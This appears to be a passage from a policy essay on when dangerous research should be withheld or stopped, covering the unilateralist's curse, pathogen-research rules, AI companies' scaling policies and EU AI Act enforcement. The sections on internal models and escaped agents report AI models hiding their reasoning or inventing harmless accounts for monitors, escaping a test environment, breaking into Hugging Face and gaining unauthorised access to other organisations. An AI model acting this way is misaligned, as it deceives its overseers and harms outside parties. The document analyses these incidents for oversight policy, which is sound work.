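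There is little sign that the paper did any harm. MIRI tried hard to make sure it wasn't dangerous before releasing it, and Soares wrote two years later that machine learning researchers weren't using it. So Benson-Tilsen's regret seems to come more from a strict rule than from any known damage. The rule is reasonable for someone who thinks alignment research has almost no chance of success, since there is then almost no benefit to justify even a small risk. Someone more hopeful, such as Byrnes, has to weigh the risk against what the paper taught people.

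There are options between sharing intermediate results with a handful of people and sharing them with the whole field. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making, and built an atomic bomb in about three years. Soviet spies obtained the design anyway, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949. A big closed project can therefore solve a hard problem and keep its lead for a few years. That might be enough for an alignment team that needs to hold back one insight while it builds a safeguard, but it would not be enough for brain emulation, which could take decades after the first dangerous discovery.

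Benson-Tilsen hopes that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could make people afraid to share dangerous ideas, which would delay AGI considerably even if it couldn't stop people thinking. Byrnes considers a change on that scale extraordinarily unlikely. He points out that the United States once put export controls on an algorithm, but the controls didn't work and a court found them unconstitutional. He warns that researchers looking for new and more powerful kinds of AI already describe their work as making AI "controllable" or "robust". A norm that allowed people to share safety research would have to account for capabilities research described in the same terms.

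### When the most optimistic group decides

A result is harder to keep secret when several groups have it, because any one of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many releases even if every group wants only the common good. Each group estimates whether publication would help or harm the world. Some estimates are too high and others too low, but the result is released if even one group concludes that publication would help.

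Suppose publishing a certain result would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each group's estimate of that value has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A group publishes if its estimate comes out above zero, which happens with a probability p of about 16%. With N groups,

chance that somebody publishes = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Groups that have the result | Chance that somebody publishes it |
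|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

If five groups took a majority vote and kept to it, the chance of publishing a harmful result would fall from 58% to about 3%. If every group had a veto, beneficial results would often be withheld. Each group has an 84% chance of correctly judging a beneficial result worth +1, but all five would agree to publish it only 42% of the time.

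To vote, the groups have to find each other and talk, and talking about a dangerous result may spread it. Each group can also correct for the curse on its own by requiring a higher estimate before it acts. If the true values of possible results vary about as much as the errors do, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two groups should publish only when its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only when its estimate is above 1. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly offer less than their own estimate, because winning suggests that they have overestimated.

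Scientists have sometimes acted together. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines the next year. Secrets have been harder to keep when more people held them. Probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked in the late 1970s, and all kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

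*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the idea on historical grounds, citing the original paper's admission that people who acted alone may have done more good than harm overall. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that strong pressure on scholars to conform used to offset the curse. Science now gives prizes for being first, so less of that pressure remains.

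*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating the unilateralist's curse as something that affects all agents, however they reason. The original paper on the curse also accepts that rational agents can allow for it without communicating. But a research group under pressure to publish is unlikely to make this adjustment well, and it may not know how many other groups have the same result.

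The table probably exaggerates the problem for AI safety, because it assumes that the groups make independent mistakes. Safety researchers read the same forums and often share the same theories, so an extra group adds less to the chance of a bad release, though a vote also does less to prevent one. Either way, before publishing a result that could greatly help AI builders, a group should find out whether others have it and chose not to publish. If several did, that is evidence that the group has missed something.

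### Models that stay inside the company

AI companies face a similar decision about whole models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. According to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a harmless account of it for human monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

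Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Keeping a model internal removes most of the danger that customers will use it to write malware, and it prevents rivals from training their own models on its answers. But it doesn't remove the danger from a model that the staff can't control, because the company is still running it, probably with access to code and computers that no customer would get. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That incident is strong evidence for Anthropic's reply.

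Keeping a model internal also doesn't stop information about it from getting out. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. Every competitor learned from the announcement that a model could do this, and the news probably made it easier for them to raise money to build one. Thieves would also have more reason to try to steal the model's files.

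Some people see a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and sell products based on them for science, mathematics and business. This would spread some of the benefits and make misuse harder. It would also leave a few companies with much stronger AI than everyone else, which they could use to build the next model, and independent researchers couldn't study how the internal models fail. Mills found employees who feared that executives would put profit before safety, so outside oversight would matter more than it does under ordinary release. A company could start by giving a few outside testers full access to the internal model. It could also restrict what the model may do for the company's staff, since a model too hard to control for public release is also a poor choice for unsupervised research.

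## When should such research stop, and who should decide?

A research programme is easiest to stop before it has hired anyone. By the time it produces something dangerous, it has staff, backers and a plan for the next step, and the people who best understand the danger usually earn their living from the work. Some employees of AI companies already think their employers should stop training stronger models, but they don't have the authority to make that decision.

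### Why projects carry on

Money already spent is a poor reason to continue, since it is gone either way, but whoever approved the spending may not want to admit a mistake. Researchers who have given ten years to a method can't easily move to another field, and those with rivals can tell themselves that stopping would achieve nothing because the rivals would continue. The endpoint also tends to stay a few years away. Byrnes's date for a human connectome, for example, has slipped from the 2030s to 2040 or later.

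On a knee curve there is also a sound argument for continuing, because nobody can undo the harm already done. Suppose leaks from a half-finished project have made the world worse by 3 units. More work has a 5% chance of success, which would bring the total to +40, and a 95% chance of causing further leaks, which would bring it to −5. The expected value of continuing is

0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 5 = −2.75

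This is slightly better than stopping at −3, so the team should continue, even though the world would be better off if the project had never begun. But if the real chance of success is 2%, the value of continuing is −4.1 and the team should stop. The break-even chance is about 4.4%. After ten years of work, few teams could judge impartially whether their chance was above or below that, so they should set the conditions for stopping before they start.

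### What a stopping rule needs

Researchers who promise to stop must name a trigger that outsiders can observe. A promise to stop "if the work becomes dangerous" is nearly useless, because people will disagree about whether it has. An interpretability group could agree to stop publishing if one of its methods cut the computing power needed for training by a fifth. An emulation project could agree to stop if a simulated piece of cortex learned a new task from far fewer examples than existing AI needs. They should set the trigger some way short of the real danger, because tests miss things and results take time to check.

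The team also has to decide in advance what it will do and what would allow it to start again. Someone must be able to make the team comply, preferably someone who controls the money, computers or permits and gains nothing if the work continues.

A project's dangerous results still exist after it stops. An AI project still has its model files, and a brain project still has its scans and a staff who remember how everything worked. If those people lose their jobs, an AI company may hire them. A good stopping rule specifies who will guard the files and who may see the results, and provides enough money to keep the staff employed on something safer.

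### American rules on enhanced pathogens

The United States has tried to regulate research that makes dangerous microbes more dangerous for longer than anyone has tried to regulate AI. Its rules have changed repeatedly since the H5N1 ferret experiments.

| Date | Rule | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Pause in funding for work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or harmful | Affected 18 projects at first |
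| December 2017 | Health department reviews projects on enhanced pandemic pathogens before funding them | Four projects reviewed by July 2025: three changed, one not funded |
| May 2024 | Broader policy, due to take effect in May 2025 | Overtaken by the 2025 order |
| May 2025 | Executive order suspending "dangerous gain-of-function" research | 40 projects suspended |
| July 2026 | Ban on federal funding for research with any of seven dangerous outcomes | The 40 stay suspended until the new system is ready |

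The figures for the 2017 framework come from *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. For two of the four projects, reviewers recommended changes but found no feasible, less risky way to answer the same question. Over roughly the same period, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year under separate rules for dangerous microbes and toxins. Most of that work wouldn't have made a pandemic more likely, so the low number of reviews doesn't prove that the framework failed. But NIH, which wanted to fund the research, also decided which projects to refer for review.

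The criterion for review was also vague. Agencies had to refer work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* recounts that the GAO asked the health department in 2023 to define the phrase. The department had not done so by December 2025. The review also produced only a nonbinding recommendation, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. So few cases were reviewed, and so little was published about them, that outsiders can't tell whether dangerous proposals were rare or never reached the reviewers.

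President Trump signed the executive order on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months. According to the Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (Huxiu, 2026), about half the suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others study antibodies. A stop with no date or condition for restarting can therefore hold up useful work for a long time.

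The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) comes closer to a complete stopping rule than anything before it. Its definition of high-risk research lists seven outcomes, including making a microbe spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Federally funded researchers who find that their work may meet the definition must halt it immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. A single independent body will review borderline proposals, and each year it may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous.

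The condition that triggers the ban is still the policy's weak part. Research falls under the ban only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", and according to a footnote, people should weigh those consequences against possible medical benefits. So researchers must make a difficult judgement before they know whether the ban applies. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told the reporters that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to frighten people away from infectious disease research altogether. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the American Society for Microbiology argued for investing in safer laboratories and training instead of prohibiting the work.

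The policy does less about dangerous results that already exist. It requires a laboratory to stop work but mostly leaves custody of the microbe to older regulations. It only asks journals to consider stricter review of risky manuscripts. It generally exempts purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, until somebody plans to make one.

Federal oversight largely doesn't cover privately funded research. In 2022, for example, Boston University researchers gave an early strain of the COVID-19 virus the spike protein of the Omicron variant. The university said it had paid for the experiments itself and so didn't have to clear them with NIH. Under the 2026 policy, a university that receives federal money would have to report such work every year, but the policy only encourages it to stop the work. An institution with no federal money wouldn't have to report it. According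 to the policy, a complete ban would need a new law.

Byrnes used this kind of gap to argue that governments are very unlikely to halt basic AI research worldwide. He wrote that people may still legally do basic research that could lead to cheap uranium enrichment or home-made plagues, and that nobody has ever been responsible for checking it. That overstates the lack of supervision, at least for researchers with federal grants. But a rule enforced by withdrawing grants would not affect most leading AI research, which is privately funded.

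### AI companies' own rules

In 2023 Anthropic made a promise that looked much like a stopping rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

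The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic will not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. The policy cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

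| Ability that triggers precautions | Main source of danger | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Customers and thieves | Keep existing filters, access controls and security |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to invent new ones | Customers and thieves | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments |
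| Sabotage by a misaligned AI with wide access | Use inside AI companies | Publish reports on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
| Automating or greatly speeding up research, including AI research | Internal use, insiders and theft | Better security, full logs of AI development, alignment tests and outside review |

The policy covers internal use, which matters because an automated researcher works inside the company. But the planned precautions do not include halting training. The company must explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks, and it makes that judgement itself.

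Anthropic turned on stronger protections against weapons misuse in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold. The threshold for AI research is harder to apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress reaches double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause.

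METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is too uncertain to show whether progress has doubled. It also covers clearly defined tasks, whereas the threshold refers to overall capability. If crossing the threshold triggered an automatic halt, the difference between 1.9 and 2.0 would be worth billions of dollars, and the company should not be the one measuring it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, considers the old strategy of making specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky has a point, since a company that commits to tests years ahead may choose the wrong ones. But if the company faces no penalty for missing a goal, it has little reason to stop when stopping is expensive.

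Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable for one company, but if every leading developer makes the same argument about the others, nobody stops. The policy partly addresses this with commitments that apply when Anthropic is confident that its competitors are doing the same. These commitments could support an agreement if outsiders could check who was complying, but for now Anthropic decides whether they apply.

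Other companies had similar escape clauses in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's April version required safeguards during development, before any release, if a model reached the highest risk level. It also let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable protections. In September, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

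Developers face some outside enforcement. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Under SB 53, California can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own published safety frameworks. But a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification, so the law does more to discourage secret violations than to stop developers from weakening their promises.

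In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model and, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also paused the general release of new advanced models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders cannot check that condition. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current, so it had paused without adding a rule that would require it to do so again.

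The pause doesn't seem to have frightened investors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates. But six weeks is short, and investors might react differently to a pause with no end date. Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and he has proposed principles for legislation.

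### Escaped agents and European law

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators some power over the most capable models, but it may not cover the stage at which several of them did harm. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations that summer.

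The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission was assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal cases could open in December, though the decision might slip into January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

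*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. If the agents were running on unreleased models in a laboratory test, the companies can argue that the whole episode is exempt.

The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment. These companies meant their tests to stay inside such an environment, which weakens the case for applying the exclusion to the break-in at another company's computers. The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from development as well as from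 sale and use. That duty would be hard to fulfil if everything before release were exempt. If the models involved were already on sale, the exemption wouldn't apply.

Exempting research makes sense for most products, because a faulty prototype usually harms nobody outside the laboratory, but it makes much less sense for an AI agent that can reach the internet or a model that its developer never intends to sell. If the companies' reading is right, a developer could automate its research with a dangerous internal model for years while having very few duties to European regulators. Legislators could close this gap by applying the duties once a model showed certain abilities in testing, whether or not anyone planned to release it.

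### Can funders tell when to stop?

A funder can stop a project without any new law by refusing to pay the next instalment. Staged grants work best when the funder reviews the project and decides whether to continue just before the dangerous part, while stopping would still leave nothing harmful behind. The review has to be fairly accurate for this to work.

The hypothetical agenda in the earlier estimate had a 5% chance of finishing and an expected value of +0.30. Suppose a reviewer looks at each project after the early stage and correctly stops half of those that would have stalled midway. If the reviewer also stops 10% of the projects that would have got further, the expected value rises to about +0.41. If the reviewer wrongly stops 20% of them, it falls to about +0.22, which is worse than having no review. Stopping half of all the projects at random would lower it to −0.35. The few projects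 that finish provide all the benefit in this example, so a review that stops too many of them by mistake lowers the expected value.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that funders can judge this well. Researchers have often said they were accepting a little acceleration of AI in return for a lot of safety, and the results have been bad. Grantmakers didn't foresee this, and they also funded work that was significantly more harmful. Benson-Tilsen therefore wants this record to carry substantial weight in funding decisions, even after someone has examined the particular case. On that view, the average agenda does harm, and a funder who can't identify the exceptions should refuse to fund any agenda.

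Byrnes agrees that funders should start sceptical, but thinks they have to evaluate the argument, because some mistakes are easy to identify. He describes a researcher who moved from academic work on new kinds of AI to a safety training programme, and then to a better-paid job doing the same work at a nonprofit supposedly focused on safety. Byrnes thinks this researcher is sincere but is simply speeding up AI. A reviewer who asked what the research would enable might have refused the grant.

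They also disagree about what happens if funders refuse. If treaties and social pressure can delay AGI as much as Benson-Tilsen hopes, turning down a promising project does little harm. Byrnes expects AGI to arrive sooner or later whatever safety funders do. He thinks most plans, including his own, will probably fail, so funders should look for the least bad one. Someone who shares that outlook has to accept more risk than someone who expects a long delay.

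A poor record is a good reason to refuse by default, but it shouldn't rule out a case as specific as Byrnes's for mapping the brain's drives. An applicant should have to name the intermediate products, explain who else could use them, and say which result would show that the plan had failed. The funder can then write into the first grant that the work must stop if that result occurs.

Independent reviewers should then decide whether the condition has been met. The American policy requires a university's review panel to have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. This is a reasonable model, though a small field may have trouble finding five such people. The funder should also set aside money at the start for securing the results and paying the staff after a stop, so that researchers don't have to choose between hiding a bad result and losing their jobs.
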